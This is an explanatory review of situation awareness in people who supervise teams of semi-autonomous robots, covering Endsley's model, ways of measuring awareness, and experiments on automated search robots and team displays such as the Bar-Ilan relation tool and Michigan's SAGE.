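# Situation awareness in people who supervise teams of semi-autonomous robots, and how displays of robot state affect it

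## Situation awareness and the supervision of robot teams

Situation awareness is a person's working knowledge of what is happening in a place or system they have to deal with. The phrase was first used by fighter pilots. In the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, adopted it and extended its use to air traffic control, power stations and operating theatres. It also applies to people who supervise teams of semi-autonomous robots, which do part of a task alone and need a person for the rest. These supervisors often can't see the robots directly and learn nearly everything about the team from a screen, so the screen's design strongly affects how much they know.

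For example, one supervisor might have three wheeled robots searching a damaged office building. Each robot drives itself along a route, maps the rooms it passes and flags anything that might be a person. While the supervisor is checking a possible casualty in robot 1's video, the signal icon beside robot 3 drops from strong to weak. Noticing the change is *perception*. *Comprehension* is understanding what the change means for the search: robot 3 has gone behind a concrete stairwell, its video is about to become unreliable, and no other robot is covering the east wing. *Projection* is predicting what will happen next, such as the robot losing contact in another minute and stopping, which would leave four rooms unsearched unless somebody turns it round or parks robot 2 nearby to relay the signal.

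Awareness can fail at any of these points. One supervisor, absorbed in the casualty, may never look at the icon. Another may see it but take it for the usual flicker. A third may understand that the link is going but assume it will last long enough to finish with robot 1 first. A louder alert would help the first supervisor but not the third.

### Endsley's model

The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection in a definition she published in 1988. She restates it in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's 1995 conference proceedings, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. She defines situation awareness as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting "their status in the near future". Endsley treats it as a state of knowledge, separate from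 the work of acquiring that knowledge (looking, listening, asking) and from what the person then decides to do.

In her model, people build this knowledge through attention and working memory, and the limits of both keep it incomplete. A person can attend to only some of what the screen shows. That information goes into working memory, the small store that holds whatever someone is thinking about at the moment. There the person must combine it with other facts, compare it with their goals and predict what will happen next, and all of these tasks compete for the same limited space. Most people could not hold three robots' positions, routes and battery charges in mind while also judging whether a grey shape is a person.

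Experience helps operators get around the limit, at least partly. With practice, they build mental models, which are long-term knowledge of how their machines and surroundings behave. An operator who has lost a few robots behind stairwells recognises the pattern when the signal falls, without having to reason that a thick wall is blocking it and contact will be lost. They often know how to respond, too. They probably also check the signal icon before the robot reaches the stairwell, because mental models guide attention as well as interpretation.

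The same expectations can mislead, since people tend to see what they expect. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023), a review for military testers, gives the example of expert air traffic controllers who miss an aircraft whose type does not match the one on their flight strip.

Goals also affect what a supervisor notices. Endsley describes people as switching between two ways of taking in information. In one, a goal directs the search, as when a supervisor studies video to find casualties. In the other, a change on the display creates a new goal, such as saving robot 3. Supervisors need both, because they would miss the signal icon if they only followed their current goal, and would never finish looking at a room if they reacted to every icon.

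Charles Billings, in his commentary for the same conference, takes up Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match reality perfectly. Attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could manage with the information available, and actual awareness is what a fallible operator has. If the screen has no signal icon, even a highly skilled supervisor can't use it to check robot 3's radio, and Billings would class that as a design problem. If the icon exists and the supervisor still doesn't know about the radio, the cause might be poor presentation or poor training. Adding information to a display therefore raises attainable awareness, while rearranging the same information can only bring actual awareness closer to it.

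### From driving one robot to supervising several

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and steps in while machines carry out the task. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes a strict definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer". The computer runs the control loop, sensing, comparing what it senses with its goal, and correcting. In the search example, the supervisor picks the rooms and each robot's computer steers.

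Someone driving a single robot with a joystick pushes left and sees the camera picture swing left. They get new information about the robot several times a second just by controlling it. A supervisor doesn't get this information automatically and has to look for it.

A supervisor of three robots can look properly at only one at a time. Suppose they give each robot 20 seconds in turn. When they return to a robot, their knowledge of it is 40 seconds old, and at half a metre per second it may be 20 metres from where they last saw it. With ten robots, the knowledge would be three minutes old and the robot up to 90 metres away. Real supervisors don't keep to a rota. They spend longer on robots that are in trouble, so their knowledge of the others is even older. How many robots one person can manage in practice depends on much more than this.

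*Still Not Solved*, Rea and Seo's (2022) review of interfaces for operating robots at a distance, describes the same problem. An operator who has given a semi-autonomous robot its command is free to do something else, but must either stay aware of that robot in the meantime or rebuild that awareness on returning, and rebuilding it takes effort and can delay the task. Rea and Seo also note that when a robot starts to move, the operator may not be able to tell whether it is acting on its own initiative or carrying out an earlier order, a confusion that rarely arises when driving a robot by joystick. Extra cameras and sensors do not reliably help, because people can attend to only so much at once. The review covers robots only up to 2022, so its account of what the machines can do is dated, though its description of the burden on a person returning to an unwatched robot is less likely to be.

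Supervisors also run into difficulty when nothing goes wrong for a long time. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, report that people whom automation has removed from direct control become less vigilant, trust the machine too much, lose track of its state, and lose manual skill. When the automation fails, they notice late and may not know what to do. In one of their examples, a Boeing 747 was gradually losing an engine over the Pacific while the autopilot compensated. The pilot did not realise until the autopilot was no longer flying the aircraft, which then stalled and fell thousands of feet.

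Kaber and Endsley distinguish a supervisor from a monitor, who only scans displays and waits for something to need attention. A supervisor can also choose a plan for dealing with a fault, give the system a new goal, or take manual control for a while and then hand it back. A person in charge of robots moves between these roles while doing the same job. If all three robots run well for half an hour, the supervisor has nothing to do except watch, and is therefore only monitoring when robot 3 reaches the stairwell.

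There is experimental evidence that monitoring an automated system reduces comprehension in particular. An operator can read every value on a screen correctly and still have little idea what the machine is doing. Green and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Endsley in which operators under full automation understood their situation less well than operators with partial automation or none.

One remedy is to automate less. Kaber and Endsley split a task into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) and assigned each to the human, the computer or both, which gave ten levels from manual control to full automation. Thirty university students then played a game in which they eliminated coloured boxes before the boxes drifted to the centre of a display. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed control back three times,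 for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times to ask questions that assessed situation awareness. Students eliminated considerably more boxes than under manual control when the computer only helped carry out actions they had chosen. When the computer also helped work out a strategy, they eliminated fewer. These results may not carry over to supervising robots, because the game was much simpler and ten-minute trials gave students little time to grow complacent.

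Endsley and Kaber (1999) argue in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that these intermediate arrangements improve awareness by keeping the operator involved. This is hard to apply to a team of robots, because staying involved with every robot takes time, and the supervisor took on several robots because each needed little of it. Rea and Seo regard high levels of automation as vital when one person manages many robots. If supervisors cannot maintain awareness by taking part in the robots' work, they depend more on the display to stay informed.

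### Measuring what a supervisor knows

Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly, so they ask people questions or infer it from what people do. The choice of method matters because each fails to measure some part of awareness.

A *freeze probe* is a question asked while the task is stopped and the screen is blank. The standard freeze-probe method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter halts a simulation at a random moment and asks, for instance, "Which robot has the weakest radio link?" A comprehension question might be "Which robot cannot finish its route without help?", and a projection question might be "Which robot will lose contact in the next minute?" The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's record.

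Endsley's advice on running the test, also in Garland and Endsley's volume, mostly serves to stop operators from preparing for it. The first freeze should come no earlier than three to five minutes in, and freezes should be at least a minute apart. The questions should be a random sample from everything the operator needs to know, because people shift their attention towards whatever they expect to be asked, and an apparent gain in one area may only reflect attention taken from another. Operators should guess when unsure. Researchers must first establish what the operator needs to know, usually through long interviews with experts, in a procedure called goal-directed task analysis.

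The most common worry about SAGAT is that stopping the task changes it. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions between them. In a third of the missions the pilots knew there would be no stop, in another third they expected a stop that never came, and in the rest they expected a stop and got it. They shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. They were shot down slightly more often when they expected a stop that never came, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = .22).

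Endsley concluded that neither the freeze nor the threat of it disturbs performance, which is a strong conclusion to draw from six people. Her analysis also treated the 90 missions as separate cases instead of comparing each pilot's missions with one another, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

A freeze probe also tests only what a person remembers at that moment, and this limitation matters more for displays. A supervisor with a clear screen may see no reason to memorise three battery levels that they can check in half a second, and will then do badly on a question about batteries despite being able to manage them.

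*Live probes* avoid this problem by leaving the task running. In the standard version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a signal tells the operator that a question is waiting. They accept it when they have a moment, then answer with the displays still in view. A question might be "Is robot 3's signal stronger or weaker than robot 2's?" The time they take to answer correctly measures their awareness. Somebody who already knows replies at once, somebody who knows where to look takes a little longer, and somebody who has lost track of the robots has to search. The delay before accepting the question gives a rough idea of how busy they are. But the question may draw the operator's attention to a robot they had forgotten, and a badly overloaded operator may not accept it at all, so the method can lose data at the moments of most interest.

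It is far cheaper to ask people how aware they felt. The usual instrument is the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire that operators normally fill in afterwards. In its short form they rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood the situation, how much it demanded of their attention, and how much attention they had to give. The usual score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

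A supervisor who rates understanding 5, demand 3 and supply 4 scores 6. If the next trial is more hectic and demand goes up to 6, the score falls to 3, although by the supervisor's own account they understood the situation just as well. This is why critics complain that SART largely measures workload, meaning how much of a person's mental and physical capacity a task takes up. Self-rating has a more basic weakness too. The supervisor who never saw robot 3's icon change does not know that there was anything to miss, and has no reason to give a low rating. (How far such ratings follow tested knowledge is a question with its own body of evidence.)

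The remaining approach is to infer awareness from behaviour, such as how many seconds passed between the drop in signal and the command that turned robot 3 round. This avoids interrupting the operator. Endsley warns, however, that good awareness only makes good performance more likely. Operators can understand a situation and choose badly, or choose well and press the wrong button. She cites a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6% of the cases involved poor decisions by crews who appeared to have understood the situation well enough. Poor awareness does not always lead to a bad outcome either. A pilot who becomes disoriented at high altitude, for example, will often come to no harm. A supervisor who turns robot 3 round in good time may have foreseen the loss of contact, or may have wanted the robot somewhere else.

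Workload needs to be measured separately because it does not reliably indicate situation awareness. A supervisor of three healthy robots may have little to do and still not know what is happening, while a very busy supervisor may be well aware of it. The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Its six items are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

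The performance item asks people how successful they think they were at the task they were given. Researchers often report it alone as *perceived performance*. On the standard form, the scale runs from perfect to failure, so a low score means the operator was satisfied, which is easy to misread in a table of results. The item does not measure how well people actually did or how much they knew. Someone who never found out that a robot had stopped might rate the search a complete success.

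### The charge of circularity

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is something that can be measured. At the 1995 conference, John Flach argued that the term began as a description of how well a pilot was in touch with events, but that people then started to use it as an explanation. They say that a pilot failed to respond to a threat because of a loss of situation awareness, but they infer the loss from the failure to respond, so the explanation is circular. Flach compares this to caloric, the substance that early physicists believed flowed between hot and cold bodies. Their measurements of heat were real and useful, but caloric explained nothing. Billings agreed that the term should not be used to explain human error and added that "you cannot measure or quantify an abstraction", although he accepted that researchers could study what an operator knows about particular features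 of a situation.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel sharpened the criticism in 2004, arguing that lack of situation awareness is a "folk model", a common-sense label that seems to explain a failure but does not show how it arose. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) summarise their argument this way in *Situation Awareness*, an editorial introducing a journal debate on the concept.

Dekker's own contribution to that debate is angrier and more concerned with consequences. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), he writes that a loss of situation awareness is "merely the difference between what you knew then versus ...". After an accident, anyone can find something the operator was unaware of. He says that 85% of the Australian air safety bureau's reports in 1996 referred to such a loss, and describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness"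 and was therefore negligent in the deaths of two people.

Endsley replied in the same issue. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, she argued that situation awareness is a valid and distinct construct with a theory behind it, that it helps designers find problems in a system, and that using it does not imply blaming the operator. In a longer review of the criticisms of her model, she attributes them to misunderstandings. Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton were among those who took a position between Endsley's and Dekker's. They accepted much of Dekker's argument and proposed treating awareness as a property of a whole system of people and equipment. This idea is appealing when one person and several robots each have part of the information.

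Endsley has the stronger case on the narrow point of logic, provided that researchers measure awareness separately from the outcome. If an experimenter freezes the simulation and finds that the supervisor does not know robot 3's signal is failing, and the supervisor loses the robot a minute later, explaining the loss by the ignorance is not circular. The experimenter recorded the ignorance before the loss, and the study could have found that well-informed supervisors lost just as many robots. An investigator who infers the ignorance from the lost robot is reasoning in a circle, and most of Dekker's examples are of that kind. The 26.6% figure supports Endsley less than it appears to, since someone had to judge after the accident what those crews had understood.

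Dekker's point about hindsight still partly applies in the laboratory, because somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, whom Carsten and Vanderhaegen quote, thought it futile to look for the most important contents of situation awareness, because what any piece of data means depends on its context. An experimenter at least has to choose the questions before the outcome is known, and can publish them for others to dispute. But if the questions are about battery levels and signal strengths, supervisors will score better with a display that shows them, whether or not they needed that information to find the casualty.

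## What operators lose track of when search robots are automated

To mark a victim on the map, a person supervising robots as they search a building has to work out where the robot is, which way it and its camera are facing, and which walls on the map match the ones in the picture. So researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University used the accuracy of these marks to judge awareness as they automated different parts of the search. Lewis and Sycara (2011), in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, review four of the experiments. They expected automation to reduce awareness, in line with the out-of-the-loop problem. Marks became less accurate when they automated picture-taking, but more accurate when they automated route choice.

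### Letting the robots choose their routes

The robots were simulated wheeled machines in an office-like hall full of rooms and obstacles. The operator's screen showed a row of small live pictures, one from each robot, and a larger video from the selected robot. Below these was a map that filled in as the robots explored with their laser scanners. Operators normally drove a robot by placing a series of waypoints on the map for it to follow.

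In the first experiment, 45 people worked alone with teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. Fifteen did the whole job, 15 only explored, and 15 only searched, turning the cameras and marking victims while the robots followed set routes. The researchers took these routes from the people who explored, so the search-only condition imitated automation by replaying human driving. People who only searched found more victims than people who did the whole job, reported lower workload and marked victims more accurately (p < .0001). Accuracy fell in both groups as the number of robots rose.

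The second experiment used a real route planner, which sent robots towards places where the map was still uncertain. It involved 120 people in 60 pairs, each pair in charge of 24 robots. Half the pairs divided the robots equally and half shared all 24. Automated routes again led to more victims found and more accurate marks. Wang, Lewis and Chien (2010), in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, give the averages for the 30 pairs who shared their robots in a 25-minute search:

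| Measure | Robots planned routes | Operators set waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Area explored | 730 m² | 639 m² |
| Marking error | 0.52 m | 0.67 m |
| Times a victim left a camera's view unmarked | 69.7 | 43.1 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 31.4 s | 18.6 s |

Pairs whose robots planned their own routes found more victims, but this is weak evidence of better awareness. Their robots covered more ground, and they found about as many victims per square metre as the other pairs. On average, the other pairs abandoned 7.7 robots after one set of waypoints and never moved 4.3 robots at all.

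The last two rows suggest poorer awareness under automation. Operators with automated routes took almost 13 seconds longer to mark a victim after selecting the robot, and far more victims appeared on camera without being marked. Some of that second difference must be due to robots that never stop filming more victims. But this may not explain all of it, because pairs with automated routes missed 4.4 sightings for every victim they found, compared with 3.5 for pairs who set waypoints.

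### Does steering teach the layout?

There was good reason to expect automated routes to make marking worse. Wang and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Peruch and others, in which people who controlled their own movement through a simulated environment learned its layout faster than people who only watched. An operator who steers a robot through a junction has to study the junction, choose a turn and check that the next view is the one they expected, while a passive viewer can see the same images without doing any of this.

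Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the people who steered nevertheless marked less accurately. They may have known the layout better but been too busy to mark carefully. Or the people who watched may have learned the layout just as well, because they kept switching between robots and saw it from many viewpoints. The researchers lean towards the first explanation because of the slower marking after selecting a robot. In that explanation, the watchers' lighter workload hid their poorer knowledge of the layout. Operators with 24 robots also probably did not steer any of them enough to learn much from it.

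Lewis and Sycara propose that automation changed what operators paid attention to. Operators who set waypoints had to keep looking at the map, so they already knew roughly where a robot was and which way it faced when they selected it. Operators with automated routes could watch the small live pictures and spot victims sooner. The timings across all 60 pairs fit this account. Operators with automated routes took less time to mark a victim after it first appeared on camera (p = .034), but more time to mark it after selecting the robot (p = .009).

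This explains the timings well, but the missed sightings are a problem for it. The time from first appearance to mark covers only victims that somebody marked, and people who were watching the live pictures more closely should not have missed so many others. Lewis and Sycara report no eye-tracking, which could have shown where operators looked. They also did not ask the operators any questions about the robots, so all their conclusions about awareness rest on performance.

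Performance can improve while situation awareness gets worse. *Evaluating variable autonomy for a teleoperated navigation task* (2025) compares two ways of dividing control between a person and a remotely operated robot. One increased efficiency and reduced workload but also reduced situation awareness, while the other improved awareness but made the work less efficient.

### Pictures collected for the operator

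In the other two experiments that Lewis and Sycara review, operators still set the waypoints, but some operators had no live video. When a robot reached the last waypoint in a series, it rotated its camera and the software joined the pictures into a panorama. An icon on the map showed where each panorama was taken, and the operator could search the panorama at any time. The researchers hoped that operators would miss fewer victims if they did not have to watch several live videos at once.

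*Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Video in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Wang and colleagues, 2008) compared live video with panoramas for teams of four robots. Panoramas seemed to ease the time pressure of switching between robots, but people did somewhat better with live video, marking more victims to within 2 metres (p = .006) and to within 1.5 metres (p = .01). Lewis and Sycara take this as a sign that panoramas made marking less accurate and awareness poorer. But people with panoramas may have missed more victims, since the reliable differences were at the two most lenient distances. If they had found the same victims and only placed them less precisely, the gap should have closed as the permitted error grew.

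The follow-up is better evidence of a loss in accuracy. In *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search*, Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2009) used teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. People found as many victims with panoramas as with live video, but located them less accurately. The two groups had similar totals when victims had to be located to within 2 metres, but the panorama group fell well behind when the limit was 1.5 metres. The live-video results came from the earlier 45-person experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the displays, which weakens the comparison.

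Both groups steered, so steering cannot explain this difference. The pictures are a more likely cause. Live video from a moving robot shows how one view leads to the next, which helps the operator connect a victim to the robot's path. A panorama shows the scene from a single point, and the operator has to match it to the map afterwards. Lewis and Sycara also suggest a simpler explanation, that people with live video could drive closer to a victim and judge its distance better. If so, the panorama lowered what Billings called attainable awareness.

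A later study suggests that replacing live video with collected pictures need not make a search worse. In *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams*, Wang, Kolling and colleagues (2011) had 32 people each supervise 12 robots that explored on their own. Each person did one 15-minute search with live video and one with a queue of still pictures. The software filled the queue with the frames that showed the most unseen floor, and added a small map and more pictures of the same place on request. People found about as many victims with the queue (8.5 against 9.1 with live video) and reported lower workload. They also made fewer false marks (1 against 2.4) and missed fewer victims who had appeared on camera (7.5 against 9.3).

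Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Asynchronous displays for multi-UV search tasks*, attribute the improvement to selecting pictures that did not overlap, which spared operators from piecing together several robots' views of the same place. The experiment does not show that the queue fixed the accuracy problem, because any mark within 2 metres of a victim counted as correct, and the panorama group had fallen behind when the limit was 1.5 metres.

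The queue also led operators to take direct control of robots less often, about 5 times per search compared with 21 times with live video. The researchers acknowledge that operators gave up a complete overview of the system and would find it hard to detect errors caused by interactions among several tasks.

### Five failures that experienced operators describe

For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who had worked with robots for an average of 3.3 years, unlike the Pittsburgh volunteers, who had never controlled robots before. Their robots searched mock disaster sites, picked apples, surveyed mines, made aircraft parts and assisted in surgical training. Some had to be steered with a joystick, while others explored on their own and sent back possible finds for a person to check. Only four of the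 16 people had supervised more than one robot on their own, and none of those four had supervised more than six.

Senaratne and colleagues compare what an operator knows with what the operator needs to know at that moment. An operator needs to know little while a capable robot crosses easy ground, and more when the robot gets into difficulty. They define five kinds of mismatch between what the operator knows and needs to know.

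Operators lose awareness when they never realise that a robot needs help. Search operators described robots that drove themselves onto a train track and into a concrete ditch while the operator concentrated for too long on another robot.

It is *late* when the operator realises only after a delay. In one case, two robots tried to pass each other in a narrow tunnel while the operator was busy with another screen.

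*Inaccurate* awareness means that the operator has misread the situation. Operators saw a robot moving slowly on a rocky slope but could not judge the terrain from the screen. They took control and forced the robot upwards, and it rolled over and broke the drone on its back.

An operator with *incomplete* awareness knows only part of what they need to know and is often confused as a result. One operator picking apples with a robot could not understand why its arm had taken such a strange path. The software had calculated eight possible paths and chosen one at random.

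*Excess* awareness is knowing more than the task requires, which wastes attention and may tire the operator. No interviewee gave a specific example, but a few said that operators unwilling to delegate try to keep track of everything.

Eleven people described acting late, and nine described missing an action. As with self-ratings, people can only report failures they know about, so these figures are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. Excess awareness may be missing from the examples because it leaves no damage for people to notice. The researchers also explained Endsley's model to each person beforehand and began their analysis with categories such as delayed and missed actions, so the framework partly reflects the questions they asked.

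The idea of required awareness is useful for interpreting the Pittsburgh results, although Dekker's objection about hindsight applies here too. An operator whose robots plan their own routes may not need to know exactly where robot 17 is until it films a victim. The operator then needs some seconds to work out where it is. This delay matters little when the victim cannot move, but a robot about to lose its signal may lose it before the operator catches up.

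The people interviewed usually had less to keep track of when there was more automation. But two of them described having more to keep track of in a system where the robot could change its own level of autonomy. They had to notice each change and decide whether they agreed with it, and when they disagreed, they sometimes had to "fight for control".

### Returning to a robot after looking away

Ten of the 16 people kept up their awareness by scanning the display regularly. Some who ran several robots also kept a rough mental count of the time since they last looked at each one. This took effort, and one search operator said that it was hard to return to the original task after a scan. When two robots needed help at once, operators sometimes stopped one of them, because switching between them could mean "losing both".

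Seo and Young (2021), in *What happened while I was away?*, propose helping operators catch up as they switch between robots. They take the idea from films and video games, which use transitions to orient the viewer between scenes. When the operator selects a new robot, the interface would highlight what happened to it in the meantime, its current state and how it differs from the previous robot. For example, if a supervisor returned to robot 3 after 40 seconds, the screen might retrace the robot's route on the map and mark where its signal fell before opening its camera view.

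Designers of drone control stations had already worked on part of this problem. Wright, Ruff and colleagues (2009) describe a "fly out, fly in" transition, in which a computer-generated view carries the operator from one drone's camera to another's over several seconds. This could help the operator understand where the second drone is, but Seo and Young also want to show what the operator missed.

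Seo and Young call their work an "initial exploration and analysis", and no one appears to have published a test of whether it improves operators' awareness. Such a test would have to include the time the transitions take. In the four-robot Pittsburgh experiment, people with live video did better the more often they switched between robots, and a pause of several seconds at every switch would discourage frequent switching. The transition would need to save more time than it takes, perhaps by shortening the 31 seconds that operators with automated routes took to mark a victim after selecting a robot.

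## Displays that show the team instead of each robot

Some facts about a team of robots do not show up in any one robot's window. In the search example, no robot is covering the east wing once robot 3 loses contact, and a supervisor can only discover this by comparing the positions of all three robots. If each robot has its own window, the supervisor has to make that comparison mentally. Some designers have tried to spare supervisors this work by showing the whole team in one picture.

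The comparison is hardest to maintain when the robots depend on each other from second to second. For example, three robots driving in a triangle can all be working properly even as they lose the formation.

### Drawing the formation

In *Experiments with an Ecological Interface for Monitoring Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams* (2006), Kaminka and Elmaliach tested a display built for this problem at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Their robots were Sony AIBOs, which are small, four-legged and doglike. The operator steered one robot with a mouse and could not see any of them directly. The others kept their places by themselves, using a camera and an infrared distance sensor, and did not communicate with each other. The operator was therefore partly a driver, and these robots did much less on their own than the Pittsburgh robots that planned their own routes.

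The display, called the relation tool, is a small drawing in which coloured dots joined by lines stand for the robots. When three robots walked in a triangle, the leader's dot stayed fixed. The horizontal position of a follower's dot showed its angle to the leader, and the vertical position showed its distance. The triangle stretched when a robot lagged behind and skewed when the leader turned sharply. A follower's dot grew to medium size when the robot began to lose sight of the leader now and then, and became large when the robot had lost the leader completely and could not go on. A dashed line marked the greatest distance the followers could sense, so the operator could judge how far a robot might stray before it lost the leader.

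In the other task, two robots walked side by side, pushing a light bar. The drawing was just two dots joined by a line. The height of each dot depended on the angle at which that robot saw a coloured mark on the bar. A level line meant the robots were moving at the same speed, and a sloping line meant one was getting ahead.

The software worked out the robots' relative positions from each robot's own readings: the direction of its camera, the distance measured by its infrared sensor and the objects it recognised. An overhead camera would have made the drawing easy to produce, but few real sites have one. The robots' readings were noisy, so the software averaged the most recent ones to stop the dots from jumping.

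### Effects on failures, time and consistency

Nineteen people did the pushing task and 25 did the formation task. Nearly all were male students, mostly in computer science, and none had controlled several robots before. After about 25 minutes of training, each person tried every version of the display in random order. The baseline display was a split screen showing the video from every robot.

In the pushing task, people kept the robots better aligned when they saw only the drawing than when they saw only the split-screen video (p < .014). They even did slightly better with the drawing alone than with the drawing and video together. This is not very surprising, because operators only had to keep the robots level, without steering the bar anywhere, and the drawing in effect showed them live the error that the researchers were measuring. *Robust Multi-Robot Formations under Human Supervision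 and Control* (Elmaliach and Kaminka, 2008) also reports that the robots finished the 1.8-metre walk fastest when operators had video alone. Elmaliach and Kaminka suspect that these operators did not know how the two robots compared and simply pushed ahead.

In the formation task, the researchers counted how often a follower briefly lost track of the leader. The drawing plus the leader's video was the best display on an open course and a course with one obstacle. Compared with the split screen, it led to fewer losses (p < .011 and p < .04) and faster completion (p < .015 and p < .02). Losses per second also fell, so the shorter runs do not explain the drop in losses. *Single-Operator Control of Multi-Robot Teams* (Elmaliah, 2004), the thesis behind these papers, reports the same pattern for serious breaks, in which a robot missed the leader for ten camera frames in a row.

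The largest effect was on how much operators differed from one another. On the open course, the standard deviation of the number of losses was 319 with the split screen, 33 when the drawing was added, and 7 with the drawing and the leader's video. The standard deviation of completion time was 25.5, 12.0 and 9.2 seconds, respectively. Kaminka and Elmaliach conclude that the drawing made operators more consistent.

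The chart of average losses only goes up to 120, so a standard deviation of 319 means that a few people lost the formation hundreds of times while most did far better. The drawing may have helped mainly by preventing these extreme cases. But the figures for the open course are inconsistent. With so much variation among 25 people, a p-value of .011 would require the averages to differ by about 150 losses, which is more than the chart's full range, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. The figures for the one-obstacle course do not have this problem.

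Kaminka and Elmaliach expected the drawing to reduce operators' mental load, but they did not measure workload or ask operators what they knew. Their evidence is about control of the robots. They also cannot separate the effect of the shape from that of the growing dots and the dashed line, which were themselves warnings.

### SAGE and the MAGIC contest

A formation has a correct shape, so the operator can see at a glance when something is wrong. Robots exploring a large site have no such shape, so the designers of a team display must decide what should be brought to the operator's attention.

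Team Michigan faced this problem in the Multi-Autonomous Ground-robotic International Challenge (MAGIC), which the US and Australian militaries held in Adelaide in November 2010. *Progress towards multi-robot reconnaissance and the MAGIC 2010 Competition*, by Olson, Strom and colleagues, describes the rules. Each team's robots had to map a showground 500 metres square and neutralise simulated bombs and hostile people. Two operators could help, but the judges penalised the time they spent interacting with the system. Michigan entered 14 robots, which found their own paths and recognised hazards. Software at a ground station gave them places to explore, and an operator could overrule it.

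One of the team's four displays was SAGE (Situations, Actions, Goals and Environment). Crossman, Marinier and Olson, in *A Hands-Off, Multi-Robot Display for Communicating Situation Awareness to Operators*, explain how it ran without anyone touching it. At least half of the screen always showed the whole team from above. The software calculated a box enclosing every active robot and moved the viewpoint closer or further away until the box fitted the screen. The viewing angle never changed, so that operators would not become disoriented. Each robot had a marker showing its identity, type, heading and status, which stayed the same size so that operators could still see it when the team spread out. A line connected each robot to its destination, which helped with projection. Unexplored ground was dark, and people the robots had seen faded from the map as the sighting got older.

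The rest of the screen showed kinds of events that the team had decided in advance were important, such as a robot finding a new object, a robot starting to neutralise a bomb, or a civilian getting too close to one. SAGE detected some of these from messages the system already produced, including each robot's current task. It inferred others, such as civilians in danger, which it found by combining the map with the robots' reports of objects. Each kind of event had its own preset view. A new object appeared from an angle with its surroundings, while a neutralisation appeared close up from behind the robot. The view zoomed in from a distance as its panel slid into place, so the operator could see where on the site the event was happening.

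Each event also had a priority. SAGE put high-priority panels at the top and added each new panel below existing ones of the same priority, so those did not move. It showed at most two low-priority panels at once, but up to four of medium or high priority. The robots could not tell whether they had already seen an object, so they could report the same one more than once. SAGE merged reports of the same kind from the same area, and each repeat kept the panel from fading. It merged 46 of the 156 reports that could have been duplicates.

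Crossman and colleagues counted the events that remained after merging. Over the three phases of the contest, the totals were:

| Priority | Events detected | Events displayed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 128 | 128 |
| Medium | 78 | 45 |
| Low | 110 | 66 |

They take this as evidence that SAGE prioritised events successfully. It shows that the software followed its rules, but operators may not have noticed every panel, and the designers may have ranked some events wrongly. In the second phase, 68 of the 85 events were high priority, and a ranking that puts so many in the top class does little to direct attention. Some panels vanished almost as soon as they appeared, because the planning software kept giving a robot a task and taking it away.

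### What a contest win can show

Michigan won, and Crossman and colleagues give SAGE part of the credit, but they acknowledge that they could not compare the team's performance with and without it in the contest. The five finalists differed in their robots, sensors, maps and division of work, and Michigan had twice as many robots as the next largest team. Operators could also find everything they needed on the other three displays. In *Exploration and Mapping with Autonomous Robot Teams*, Olson, Strom and colleagues believe the quality of their maps was the most important reason for the win.

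A contest is better evidence that a system can work at all. Michigan's robots operated for hours on ground the team did not control, and neutralised five of the six stationary bombs in each of the first two phases. But they were less independent than the ratio of seven robots to one operator suggests. The operator who assigned tasks gave 4.25 commands a minute on average. In the third phase, the robots covered only 16% of their total distance on tasks that the software had chosen. Time ran out in that phase while a hostile person and a civilian were still blocking the way in.

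An earlier version of Michigan's system provides better evidence than the trophy for showing the robot team as a whole. It gave operators a separate map for each robot, and Olson and colleagues found that operators could not handle more than five or six robots that way. The developers observed this while building the system, not in a formal experiment. The shared map also helped the software to plan, so the improvement did not come only from what operators could see.

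### What the team picture leaves out

A triangle on a screen can look perfect while one of the robots is about to run out of power or walk into a box. Hiding the individual views became a problem on the hardest Bar-Ilan course, where the robots had to weave between two obstacles. The drawing with only the leader's video no longer had a reliable advantage over the split screen (p ≈ .15 for losses). The drawing with video from all three robots was now the best display. It reduced losses compared with the split screen (p < .014) but did not save time (p = .48).

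Kaminka and Elmaliach believe that operators needed the followers' cameras to watch obstacles that the leader had already passed. This is plausible, but their collision data neither support nor contradict it, because they checked only seven operators' runs and found two or three collisions with each display. Elmaliah's thesis claims that the drawing and all the videos together overloaded people on the one-obstacle course. The same data are too limited to support this claim, which is based on collisions, because Kaminka and Elmaliach report only one on that course.

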